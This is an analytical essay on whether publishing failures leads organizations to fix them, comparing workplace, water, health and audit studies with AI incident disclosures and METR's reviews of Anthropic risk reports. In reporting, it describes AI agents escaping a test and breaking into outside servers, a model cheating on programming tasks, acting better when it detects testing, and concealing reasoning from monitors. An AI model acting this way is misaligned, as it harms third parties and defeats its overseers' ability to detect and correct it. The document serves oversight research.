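Anthropic said it began its July search because OpenAI had gone public two days earlier, and it commended OpenAI for publishing. The claim is believable because companies usually have little reason to credit a rival with helping expose their own failures. The timing also supports it, since the transcripts had been available for months and Anthropic took one day to find three incidents once it looked.

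OpenAI's short notice that models had escaped from a test was enough for another company to know what to look for in its own records. On July 24, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more information about the break-in, and OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. OpenAI published the technical report five weeks after its first announcement. By then Anthropic had finished its first search and published the results.

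Anthropic drew on the fuller details of OpenAI's incident to build simulated scenarios that tested how its own models would behave, and it thanked OpenAI for sharing the information publicly.

A private message from OpenAI to a few people at other AI companies could perhaps have prompted the same search. Such targeted distribution might have spared OpenAI some embarrassment, but OpenAI would have had to guess which companies had a similar problem, and Anthropic didn't know that it had one. Publication also let reporters and politicians ask every other developer whether it had checked.

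An earlier disclosure in the same chain had a weaker effect because it prompted OpenAI to check for the wrong thing. When Hugging Face announced its break-in on July 16, OpenAI's systems held the evidence of who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer worried that Hugging Face had lost its data. It apparently did not consider that its own agents might be the intruders.

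The two companies made the connection on July 20 by comparing evidence directly. OpenAI's responders, investigating the previous day's alert, had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response and had found the address of OpenAI's package server in its investigation. Neither company's evidence had been enough on its own, and a public announcement four days earlier had not led to the connection.

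Anthropic's July search is an unusually clear example of a public record leading someone other than its author to correct a fault. But it is only one case, and it doesn't show that disclosure generally makes competitors check. The incident was front-page news, and an AI company that ignored it would have looked careless if something similar came out later. Anthropic could also have found the break-ins within a few weeks anyway, since the UK AI Security Institute reported its own incident with a Claude model on August 4.

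Anthropic has since tried to make this kind of reporting routine. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes milder cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but did not publicly name the organizations, to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The people who could fix each website got the details, and other developers learned what kinds of behavior to look for.

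### Anthropic's contractor platforms

The third case least resembles the bystander experiments. Anthropic pays contractors to talk to its models and judge their answers, and uses the results in training. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that should have blocked help with biological weapons did not work on the platforms these contractors used. The Next Web reported that roughly 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many vendors' checks could not have stopped even a relatively unsophisticated attacker.

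A setting intended only for internal use had turned off the filters. It had also turned off the logging, so the conversations never entered any process for reviewing dangerous requests. The raw transcripts still existed, and Anthropic later searched them, but there was no oversight record of filters blocking or flagging requests. A monitoring team that read every alert would have seen nothing wrong, because a platform with broken logging produces the same number of alerts as one where nobody misbehaves.

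Additional readers of the February risk report could not have spotted the missing filters from the report alone, because it left out the contractor platforms.

Sending a report to more people helps when some of them have relevant knowledge of their own. Suppose five people in a company of 2,000 know how the platforms are set up. If the report goes to 200 employees at random, there is about a 41 percent chance that at least one of the five gets it, whereas all five get it if it goes to everyone. This is an advantage of broadcasting because the people writing a report can't always tell whose knowledge is relevant, especially when they don't know they have overlooked something.

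Those five people would still have to notice that something was missing, which is harder than noticing an error. If the report listed every system the assessment covered, they could more easily see that theirs was missing. Better still, the authors could ask each team whether the list was complete. If Anthropic followed its policy at the time, all regular-clearance staff received the February report while the filters were still off. One of them may have spotted the gap, but nothing in The Next Web's account suggests that it came to light this way.

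What triggered the correction is uncertain. In April, the month the gap closed, someone outside Anthropic sent the company a tip about a different problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. There is no public evidence that the investigation also uncovered the missing filters.

The contractors had access for several weeks, including about two weeks with Claude Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from the tip and closed the route the same day. The company could evidently act quickly when someone able to fix a specific fault was told about it. There was no comparable tip during the eleven months without filters.

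The August report then corrected the February rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons. As ai.rud.is pointed out, this correction was separate from the better-known change in the rating for misaligned models. Anthropic fixed the filters in April, but the published rating stayed wrong until mid-August.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap led to real harm, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it wrote that the discovery raised the likelihood of similar problems it had not found.

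The company also said it disclosed these failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps. One day after the report came out, The Next Web observed that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, but that was too soon to tell whether the disclosure had prompted others to check. Checking for this fault may also take longer than searching transcripts for internet access. Another developer would have to examine how it had set up each platform, because if the same setting had switched off its logs, there would be no alerts to search.

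## When has publication made organizations in other fields correct themselves?

AI companies have not published their failures for long enough to tell whether doing so usually leads them, or their rivals, to correct faults. For decades, governments have required other kinds of organizations to disclose their failures, and researchers have measured the results, sometimes in randomized experiments.

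Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil gave an influential account of how disclosure works in their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*. People receive information that bears on a choice they are already making, such as where to eat or whom to work for, and some choose differently. The organization notices, works out why it is losing customers or workers, and improves. Disclosure fails if people don't use the information or have no real alternative, or if the organization can do without them. The organization may also improve its published record without fixing the underlying problem.

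### Workers and investors

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety rules. It and its state counterparts inspect less than 1 percent of the country's 8 million workplaces each year, so most employers have little reason to expect a visit. In 2009, OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to fines above a cutoff, $40,000 in most regions. The offices sent these releases to local newspapers and trade publications.

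Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff to measure the effect of publicity. An employer fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the first was likely to end up in the newspaper. OSHA did not announce the cutoffs, so employers could not aim just below them. Other workplaces in the same industry and within five kilometers of an employer fined just above the cutoff went on to have 73 percent fewer violations than those near an employer fined just below it. They also had fewer serious accidents.

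An inspection, by comparison, reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 28 to 48 percent. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. The figure was at least 40 in Johnson's 2017 draft, so the estimate depends heavily on its assumptions, but the effect on neighboring workplaces is large in both versions.

Employers improved only in areas with strong unions, though their own workers did not have to be union members. This fits the cycle well, because workers who read about a hazard at a nearby workplace could demand better conditions from their own employer, and the employer had more reason to listen where unions were strong. If managers had improved conditions because they concluded that OSHA was getting tougher, those in areas with weak unions should have reacted too. But heavily unionized areas differ from others in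 many ways, and those differences may partly explain the result. The American Economic Association noted in its summary of the study that the decline of unions and local newspapers might weaken the effect of press releases in future.

Investors seem to have had a similar influence on mine owners. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission have had to include their safety records in their financial reports, although those records were already public. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners did not have to file such reports. The comparison matters because safety might have been improving everywhere. If, to use invented figures, citations for safety violations had fallen by 4 percent at the other mines and 15 percent at the registered owners' mines, we could attribute only the 11-point difference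 to the new requirement.

Citations and injuries both fell by about 11 percent relative to the comparison mines. *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, by the legal commentator Karen Woody, describes a working-paper version that found a 13 percent drop in injuries among 151 owners. Productivity also fell, which suggests that some owners slowed the work to make it safer, rather than just tidying their paperwork. Registered owners may have faced other pressures that owners of the comparison mines did not, so the requirement may not explain all of these changes.

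Investors did care about the records once they saw them. Companies lost an average of 0.39 percent of their value when they disclosed that inspectors had found an imminent danger at one of their mines, according to *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, an early version of the study. For a company worth $2 billion, that is about $8 million.

Investors came across the mine records in a document they already used, and they could sell their shares if they disliked what they read. The number of people allowed to read the records did not change. A company could probably achieve more with an existing safety record by showing it to people who can act on it than by posting another copy on its website.

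### Water suppliers that improved anyway

American water suppliers also improved, though their customers have much less power. In 1996, Congress required every community water system to give its customers an annual report listing any violations of drinking water standards. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They found that the larger systems, which had to mail the report to every customer, reduced their violations by 30 to 44 percent.

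A customer who reads such a report can't switch to another water supplier, because nearly every system is a local monopoly. She can buy bottled water, but people drink only around 3 percent of the water they use at home, so this would hardly affect the supplier's sales. Customers could still complain to local politicians, and a study of one state could not rule out such complaints as an explanation.

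Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, used national data from 1990 to 2001. The law set different rules for water systems of different sizes, so the researchers could compare similar systems that differed in how widely they had to distribute their reports.

| People served | How the system had to share its report |
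|---|---|
| Up to 500 | Provide it on request |
| 501 to 9,999 | Publish it, for example in a local newspaper |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | Mail it to customers |
| 100,000 or more | Mail it and post it online |

Violations of health standards fell by about a third and stayed down for at least four years. Baker and colleagues found only weak evidence that mailing the report to every household or posting it online reduced violations further, and concluded that disclosing the information mattered more than how it was disclosed. The effect also did not vary with customers' income, race or politics. Both findings suggest that pressure from readers did not cause the decline. If it had, mailing should have reduced violations a good deal further, and the effect would probably have varied with who the customers were.

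Their preferred explanation is that the suppliers learned something from measuring and reporting their own performance. They could not test this directly, but other evidence supports it. The Transparency Policy Project, which studies disclosure, found that the reports had improved little over the years in scope, quality or use. If few customers used the reports, customers are unlikely to have caused the suppliers' improvement.

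The national estimate lacks a fully exempt comparison group, because even the smallest community systems had to provide a report on request. Other parts of the 1996 law may also explain some of the fall in violations. Still, the pattern counts against the idea that disclosure works mainly through its readers. It also resembles Anthropic's discovery of a fourth break-in while gathering transcripts for METR.

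### Information that changed little

Disclosure has had much less effect in several large experiments. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports six coordinated trials in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda; a seventh was planned but not completed. In the two months before an election, researchers gave randomly chosen voters facts about their politicians' performance, such as attendance in parliament or irregular spending, and compared these voters with others who received nothing. The researchers fixed their analysis in advance and committed to publishing the results whatever they were.

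The voters had plenty to learn, since their earlier beliefs about politicians' performance had almost no correlation with the facts (*r* = 0.05). But learning that an incumbent had done worse than they thought raised support for that incumbent by an estimated 0.4 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 2.8-point fall to a 3.5-point rise. Good news made no detectable difference either. With about 24,000 observations, the trials make a large average effect unlikely, but they don't rule out a shift of two or three points, which could decide a close race.

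The cycle seems to have failed at an early step. On average, the information did not change what voters thought of politicians' honesty or effort, and in some countries many voters had trouble understanding it. The standard version reached each voter privately, but three of the trials also included a public version, in which voters could see that others were getting the information too. In these groups, good news increased support, though mostly because of one trial, and bad news had no clear effect. These results are some evidence that common knowledge helps people act together, but much less than the laboratory game with the loudspeaker would suggest.

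A Ugandan experiment had raised hopes for this kind of program. Björkman and Svensson (2009), in *Power to the People*, studied 50 rural clinics. In the areas around half of them, community groups gave clinic staff and residents a report card on the clinic's performance and held meetings where the two groups agreed on a plan to improve it. Mortality among children under five fell to 97 per 1,000 births, compared with 144 near the other clinics, according to J-PAL's *Community-Based Monitoring of Primary Healthcare Providers in Uganda*. Four years later it was still 23 percent lower.

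In a second experiment, with 25 more clinics, similar meetings without the report cards achieved little. Residents without report cards mostly asked for things that only outsiders could provide, such as more money and faster deliveries of medicine. Those who had seen a report card picked problems that the staff or patients could fix themselves, such as absenteeism and opening hours. A record seems more useful when it shows readers something they can change.

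However, a larger attempt to repeat the original success mostly failed. Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, combined report cards and meetings in a randomized study of 187 Ugandan health centers and 7,288 households. Twenty months later, they found no average effect on child mortality, on how many people used the centers or on how closely residents monitored the staff. At the study's midpoint, fewer than one in five households near the participating centers had heard of the community meetings.

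Care did improve slightly, by 0.07 standard deviations, and the centers were about six percentage points less likely to run out of important drugs. Since residents weren't applying more pressure, Raffler and colleagues think the program affected the staff directly, much as reporting may have affected the water suppliers. Local officials, unlike residents, had an obvious way to punish a bad center, and the improvement in care nearly doubled where they attended the meetings. However, the officials chose which meetings to attend, so those centers may have been different to begin with.

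The two Ugandan studies may disagree because child mortality was much lower by the time of the larger one. The program did reduce deaths there around the centers where mortality was still high. Readers may find it easier to get a glaring fault corrected than a subtle one. The original study may also have overstated the benefit, because it had only 25 clinics in each group.

### Auditors and villagers

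Official auditors reduced corruption more than the public did in one of the best-known experiments on the subject. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages building roads with government money. Before construction began, he told a random selection of villages that government auditors would definitely check their projects. The others faced the usual chance of about 4 percent. In a separate random selection of villages, hundreds of residents received invitations to the meetings where local officials explained how they had spent the money, and in some of these villages they also received anonymous comment forms.

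Engineers later dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate what each had actually cost. In villages that did not expect an audit, about 28 percent of the reported spending was missing. Guaranteeing an audit reduced this share by about eight percentage points. The invitations increased attendance by about 40 percent, but neither they nor the comment forms detectably changed the overall amount missing.

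The invitations did help residents protect their own pay, reducing missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points. They did not reduce the amount missing from spending on materials, which were a much larger part of the budget. Olken found signs that residents knew more about the missing materials than about the missing wages, so ignorance doesn't explain the difference. A worker who recovers stolen wages keeps the money, so she has a reason to complain herself. A better road benefits everyone in the village, whoever complains, so residents face a volunteer's dilemma in which each can wait for someone else to do it.

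The choice of readers also mattered. Missing spending fell by roughly five to nine percentage points when schools distributed the comment forms, but it did not fall when neighborhood heads distributed them. The heads had ties to the village government and apparently gave the forms to people likely to comment favorably. An AI company that picks its own readers could unintentionally do the same by choosing employees who already agree with its risk assessment.

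In Olken's experiment, the auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. They found problems in 90 percent of villages, but these were mostly poor paperwork, and prosecutions were rare. The main threats to a corrupt village head were embarrassment and losing the next election, and audits had the largest effect where the head faced reelection within two years. Olken did not test audits whose results stayed secret, so his experiment can't separate the effect of the auditors from the effect of publicity, and it doesn't show that a private report to an official works better than publicity.

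It may also have underestimated the residents' effect. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a reanalysis also called *Monitoring Corruption*, separated the villages that expected an audit from those that didn't. The table gives the average share of spending missing. The right-hand column covers villages where schools handed out the invitations, with or without comment forms.

| | No invitations | Invitations through schools |
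|---|---|---|
| Usual chance of an audit | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| Certain audit | 19.2% | 20.1% |

Public participation worked almost as well as an audit when no audit was planned, but it added nothing when residents knew auditors were coming. Residents who expected an audit were also less likely to attend the meetings, speak at them or raise suspicions of corruption. Gonzalez and colleagues think these residents saw little point in checking a project that auditors would check anyway.

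This looks a lot like diffusion of responsibility, in a setting with real money at stake. The result is tentative because dividing the villages this way leaves fairly small groups. If it is right, an AI company that brings in outside evaluators should not assume its employees will stay as alert.

### Better figures, worse results

Publicity can also push an organization to improve its figures in ways that harm the public. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on how many patients died after heart bypass surgery. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) studied the effect by comparing older patients on Medicare, the public insurance program, in those two states with those in the rest of the country. They included everyone at risk of needing surgery, even people who never had an operation, so that they would also count patients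 whom surgeons turned away.

The report cards helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but they also led doctors and hospitals to choose which patients to treat. Overall, care became more expensive and health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the cards had done more harm than good, "at least in the short run".

An invented example shows how publishing death rates can tempt surgeons to turn away very sick patients. A surgeon operates on 90 ordinary patients, each with a 2 percent chance of dying, and 10 very sick ones, each with a 15 percent chance. Her expected death rate is 3.3 percent. If she turns away the very sick patients, it falls to 2 percent. But if each of them has a 30 percent chance of dying without surgery, her decision causes 1.5 additional deaths on average, and none of those deaths appears on her report card. The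 actual published figures were adjusted for how sick patients were, but surgeons can often see risks that a formula doesn't include.

Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) points out that patients were choosing hospitals while surgeons were choosing patients, so it is hard to tell which group was responsible for a change in where people went. The post also cites later work by Chen and Meinecke, who found that public report cards led to better care as well as patient selection. The harm might shrink over time if weaker surgeons improve or stop operating, or if risk adjustment gets better. But the same incentive produces both better care and patient selection, and an organization will tend to choose whichever is easier.

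The Indonesian officials also found a way around their auditors, who checked the accounts and the road but not who got the jobs. In audited villages, relatives of the project head were about 14 percentage points more likely to work on the road for pay than in other villages. Olken thinks officials replaced some of the theft with favors for their families, although relatives might also have been more reliable workers.

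Baker and colleagues tested whether water suppliers had done something similar. More disinfectant kills more germs but creates chemicals that may cause cancer over many years, and customers tend to worry more about the germs. The researchers found no sign that suppliers had traded one problem for the other, but they could not check for strategic sampling, which earlier research had found among water systems. For example, if the rules allow contamination in up to 5 percent of samples, a supplier that finds it in 3 of 40, or 7.5 percent, is in violation. Taking 30 more samples from places it knows are clean would lower the rate to 4.3 percent and remove the violation without making the water any cleaner.

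### What carries over to AI companies

The people who got results in these studies have only rough counterparts in AI.

| Who responded | What they could do | Nearest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Workers near a publicized employer | Demand safer conditions or leave | Researchers whom rival companies want to hire |
| Investors in mines | Sell their shares | Investors who see safety records alongside financial ones |
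| Indonesian auditors | Inspect the work and read their findings in public | Outside evaluators who can publish |

Researchers may be the most promising of these. Skilled AI staff are hard to replace and can find another job more easily than most factory workers. They may still keep quiet if they own shares in the company, but they would be worth listening to.

Customers are in a weaker position. A diner can compare two restaurant grades from the same inspector, but two AI companies that both rate their risk as "low" may mean different things by it. AI failures also often harm people who aren't customers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Claude broke into organizations that had nothing to do with the tests. A customer who is happy with her coding assistant loses nothing when it attacks a stranger's server, so she has little reason to switch. Fung, Graham and Weil's account therefore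 suggests that publication is fairly unlikely to make AI companies correct themselves if customers are the main readers.

The water suppliers offer a more hopeful comparison, since they improved without much help from customers. But they had official limits for specific contaminants and established ways to test for them, so a manager compiling the annual report could see immediately when the water was over a limit. There is no comparable limit for how often a model may deceive its users, and a company compiling a risk report learns only about what it thought to measure. For example, Anthropic wrote its February report without noticing that the contractor platforms had no working filters.

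There are also only a handful of frontier AI companies, so news of a failure at one can alarm few close rivals, whereas one OSHA press release could influence many nearby workplaces. But those rivals are likely to hear about the failure, and a correction at any one of them can affect millions of people. Anthropic searched its own tests after OpenAI's announcement. Like the neighboring employers in Johnson's study, it acted before anyone had accused it.

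The effect of publication is also hard to measure with so few companies. Baker and colleagues studied more than 46,000 water systems, enough to find close matches for most of them. With only five or six AI developers, all releasing new models every few months, researchers can do little more than study individual cases. The evidence from other fields may also overstate the benefits of publication. Dunning and colleagues warn that studies that find no effect are too rarely published, so some disappointing trials of disclosure have probably never been published.

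AI companies could easily respond as the surgeons did, because they usually choose their own tests. A company can improve its published results by dropping a test that its model is likely to fail, much as a surgeon can by turning away a sick patient. Adding many easy tests has the same effect as sampling clean water. A company can also improve its record by monitoring less carefully. Suppose 10 serious incidents happen in one year and the company detects 60 percent of them, so it reports six. The next year there are 20, but it has cut back its monitoring and detects only 20 percent, so it reports four even though the actual number has doubled. Readers would need to know how many runs the company checked, and how, to tell whether a lower figure means fewer incidents.

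## Has publishing findings about AI systems led to fixes?

A company that picks its own tests can improve its figures without improving its models. An outsider who picks the test, runs it on several companies' products and repeats it later gives readers a much better idea of whether anything has changed. Few people have done this with AI systems.

A company can respond to a published finding by changing a document or a practice without reducing any risk. It might correct a sentence in a risk report without changing its models or how its staff work. It might also monitor more of what its models do, but this makes no one safer if the extra monitoring never catches anything. For each case, we need to know whether a document changed, a practice changed or a risk fell.

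### Testing the same products twice

*Gender Shades* (2018), the outside audit that led NIST to compare demographic groups, is also the best-known case of a repeated test. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how accurately software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii classified people's gender from photographs, using pictures of members of parliament from African and European countries. All three products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women and did much better on lighter-skinned men.

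A single accuracy figure can hide a gap like this. Suppose a fifth of the photographs show people from one group, and a product is wrong about 30 percent of them and 1 percent of everyone else. Its overall error rate is just under 7 percent, and a customer who saw only that number would have no reason to ask about that group.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). By then, all three companies named in *Gender Shades* had released new versions, which made fewer mistakes overall and improved most on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Both products made more mistakes on darker-skinned women than any of the new versions did.

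This is about the strongest evidence available that publishing a finding about an AI system can lead to a fix. The companies changed their products, and a second measurement showed that the fault had shrunk. The audit also made the fault fairly easy to correct, because it identified particular products and a particular group of people, and a company could check its progress by running the same test.

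The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks because the first test didn't include them, so we don't know whether they improved too. For example, a named company's error rate might fall from 30 to 10 percent, while an unnamed company's rate is 25 percent in the second test. The unnamed company may have started at 45 percent, in which case both improved by 20 points and the publicity made no visible difference, or it may have started at 25 percent and not improved at all.

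The companies also knew what kind of photographs the test used, so some of the improvement could be limited to similar photographs. A lower error rate also doesn't necessarily reduce harm. Someone the software used to misjudge benefits from its greater accuracy, but she may be no better off if the police then use similar software to track her.

### Most audits lead to less

*Gender Shades* was unusual. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) reviewed 341 academic studies published between 2018 and 2022, along with audits by journalists, civil society groups, governments, consultants and law firms. They found that only some AI audit studies led to the kind of accountability their authors wanted. Product recalls, redesigns, new company policies and government restrictions were all fairly uncommon.

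The success rate is low partly because many of the 341 studies had no single company that could fix anything. Some examined datasets or the communities that an AI system affects, and others were commentary on auditing itself. The review's search also left out general journals such as *Science* and *Nature*, where some of the more influential audits may have appeared.

Birhane and colleagues call an auditor internal if it has a contract with the company it examines, even if it is a separate firm, and external if it does not. External auditors choose their own targets but struggle to get the information they need, and companies may retaliate or attack their methods. Internal auditors get access more easily, but they typically try to limit the company's liability. METR's agreements with AI companies give it some of the access of an internal auditor, although its stated purpose is closer to that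 of an external one.

The paper also treats communication and advocacy as a separate stage of the audit, after the auditor has chosen a harm, set a standard and measured performance. The audience might be the public, a regulator or an engineering team. If the auditor stops at measurement, the audit has produced a record, but somebody else still has to take the remaining steps to get the problem corrected.

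In 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which covers employers that use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote. They must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias each year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool.

Lucas Wright and colleagues searched employers' websites and found audits for only a small minority (*Null Compliance*, 2024). They could not conclude that the rest were breaking the law, because the law applies only to tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't cover it, or is ignoring the law.

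In 2025, the New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement and found it ineffective. The city relied mainly on complaints and received hardly any. Rejected applicants usually don't know that software scored them, so they are unlikely to report an employer that failed to post an audit. The comptroller's staff looked at companies that the city had already checked and found many more possible violations than the city had.

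The law does not set a level of bias at which an employer must stop using its tool. An employer could publish poor audit results every year, keep using the tool and still comply fully with this law, although it might then face a lawsuit under ordinary discrimination law.

### Grading what companies disclose

The closest thing to a repeated public test of the largest AI developers is *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models started in 2023. It scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models.

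Grading developers on transparency seemed to work at first. All eight developers included in both of the first two editions of Stanford CRFM's Foundation Model Transparency Index raised their scores, by 19 points on average. AI21 Labs gained 50 points, while OpenAI gained one. The researchers suggested that the index, together with other pressures, was encouraging companies to disclose more. That's plausible, since companies that know what they will be graded on can publish that information, but there was no comparison group of ungraded developers.

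In the 2025 edition, the average score fell by 17 points to 41, only four points above the first edition, but IBM scored 95, the highest any company has received. Stanford (2025) attributes differences between companies mainly to how much each chooses to prioritize transparency, rather than to incentives across the industry.

Part of the fall may come from changes to the index. Its researchers rewrote the questions, making several harder, and four of the 13 companies were new. The new companies alone surely don't explain the whole fall, because the other nine would have averaged about 59, roughly the 2024 figure, only if all four had scored zero. The companies in second and third place also scored lower than those in the same places the year before. But the average alone can't show how much any company's openness declined.

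The index scores documents, so a developer could in principle earn points by describing a serious weakness in detail without fixing it. To see whether disclosure leads to fixes, we need to follow one company's records over time.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR reviewed Anthropic's assessments five times between October 2025 and November 2026, each time with some material that the public did not have.

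| Review | Subject | What METR saw beyond the public version |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal review, sample test data, written answers, calls with staff |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to questions |
| April 2026 | Automated research, February report | Survey questions, details of follow-up, internal review, some monitoring results |
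| October 2026 | Misaligned models, August report | Anthropic's internal version of the report |
| November 2026 | Automated research, August report | Private version of the report and extensive other data |

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first report in the series, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations the company might later have under its own policy. Sabotage here means action that a misaligned model takes on its own and that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible.

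The most productive part of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came from a follow-up question about how much Anthropic had penalized models in training for what they wrote in their reasoning. A model penalized this way may learn to behave just as badly while leaving out the reasoning that would alert a monitor.

Anthropic first answered that the amount was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later described in a public system card how it had addressed the problem in three of its models. An ordinary reader could not have prompted this correction, because the original answer was confidential. METR only had to ask for more detail and have someone at Anthropic who was willing to look, even if it didn't know the answer was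 wrong.

The review led to other edits. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant criticisms, and the final version listed nine minor and three significant ones. The drop from 23 to 12 is a rough measure of Anthropic's response, because METR later added some criticisms and Anthropic answered others in private.

METR welcomed Anthropic's suggestion that it would reduce training pressure on the reasoning of future models, which would be a change of practice. But the problem apparently persisted. One topic in thezvi's post on the August 2026 report is Anthropic exposing models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

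METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's official answers, so that it could look for inconsistencies. Anthropic agreed and called for volunteers on Slack, but METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account matched the company's in all important respects, which is mildly reassuring. METR could not directly verify some other material, such as Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into its newer models.

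### Better arguments about the same model

For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR received a draft from Anthropic on February 11 and a revised version on March 3. METR dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones in response to the revisions. One of the significant criticisms was that Anthropic's argument relied on misalignment arising mainly from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR thought other stages might cause it too.

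These revisions improved the document, which matters to anyone who has to judge its argument. But Claude Opus 4.6 was already in public use, and the model did not change between February 11 and March 3, so the revisions did not change the risk it posed.

METR's main remaining objection was that Opus 4.6 might recognize when Anthropic was testing it and behave better than usual. METR had also seen misbehavior that Anthropic's tests had not caught. In one set of long programming tasks, the model cheated in more than 10 percent of runs, probably over twice its predecessor's rate, although METR warned that the comparison was not rigorous. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, partly because the public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

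Private information did not always reassure METR. Anthropic disclosed that it had made methodological mistakes when testing whether the model could carry out a hidden task without attracting attention, and that the model's true score was probably lower than the published one. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried about undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

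METR advised Anthropic to change its monitoring as well as its wording. Anthropic was monitoring about 10 percent of its internal use of Claude Code, its coding agent, and METR recommended getting closer to 100 percent. Full coverage would close the gaps that sampling leaves, though the monitor could still fail to recognize a problem. A later reviewer could easily check whether Anthropic had followed this advice, because coverage can be measured, unlike a promise to think harder about misalignment.

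### Sixteen employees and a miscounted answer

The February 2026 risk report also covered the danger that AI could automate research. Anthropic had to show that Opus 4.6 could not take over its researchers' work, but the model scored too well on most of the company's tests to rule this out. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey, in which it asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months if it had somewhat better tools.

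Of the 16 people who responded, eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the five who had given worrying answers and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR in private that this person had clearly been answering a different question, but that doesn't show that the person believed the model fell short of the threshold.

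METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found larger problems with the survey than the miscount. The lowest likelihood employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. An employee who thought there was a 45 percent chance that Claude could soon do a colleague's job would have given the same answer as one who thought it was impossible. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1 percent.

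The follow-up could also bias the result. If some employees had misread the question and given answers that were too alarming, and others had misread it and given answers that were too reassuring, contacting only people with alarming answers would leave the overly reassuring ones uncorrected. Employees might also find it harder to defend a worrying answer in a direct conversation than on a form. From the summaries it received, METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

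METR also raised an objection that no survey design could address. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation, but AI could speed up research dramatically while people still chose its overall direction. If models did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analyzed the results, the danger might arrive well before AI could replace all human researchers.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied substantially on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and the absence of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field of research. It therefore concluded that Anthropic was right but had provided inadequate evidence. The criticism is more useful than the agreement, because a company that uses the same weak method on a more capable model may reach a wrong conclusion.

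METR wrote two versions of its review. The original criticized the miscount, but the updated version left that criticism out because METR expected Anthropic to correct both the miscount and the report's slight overstatement of the survey's result. METR advised readers to use the original, which is sensible because an expected correction might not be published.

### What the public could not see

By the autumn of 2026, METR's criticisms were more serious. Jurkovic and colleagues tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the August report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

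After reading examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, the reviewers thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a good argument for letting outsiders read the full record, since even a careful reader of the public evidence would have formed too favorable a view. The review also shows that outsiders with this access can tell the public that the published evidence is too favorable without explaining how to evade the monitors.

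METR's review came out more than two months after Anthropic's report, so it could not improve the version that Anthropic's leaders had approved. Anthropic's feedback led METR to clarify some of its wording. The 2025 process was more useful because METR read drafts while Anthropic could still change them.

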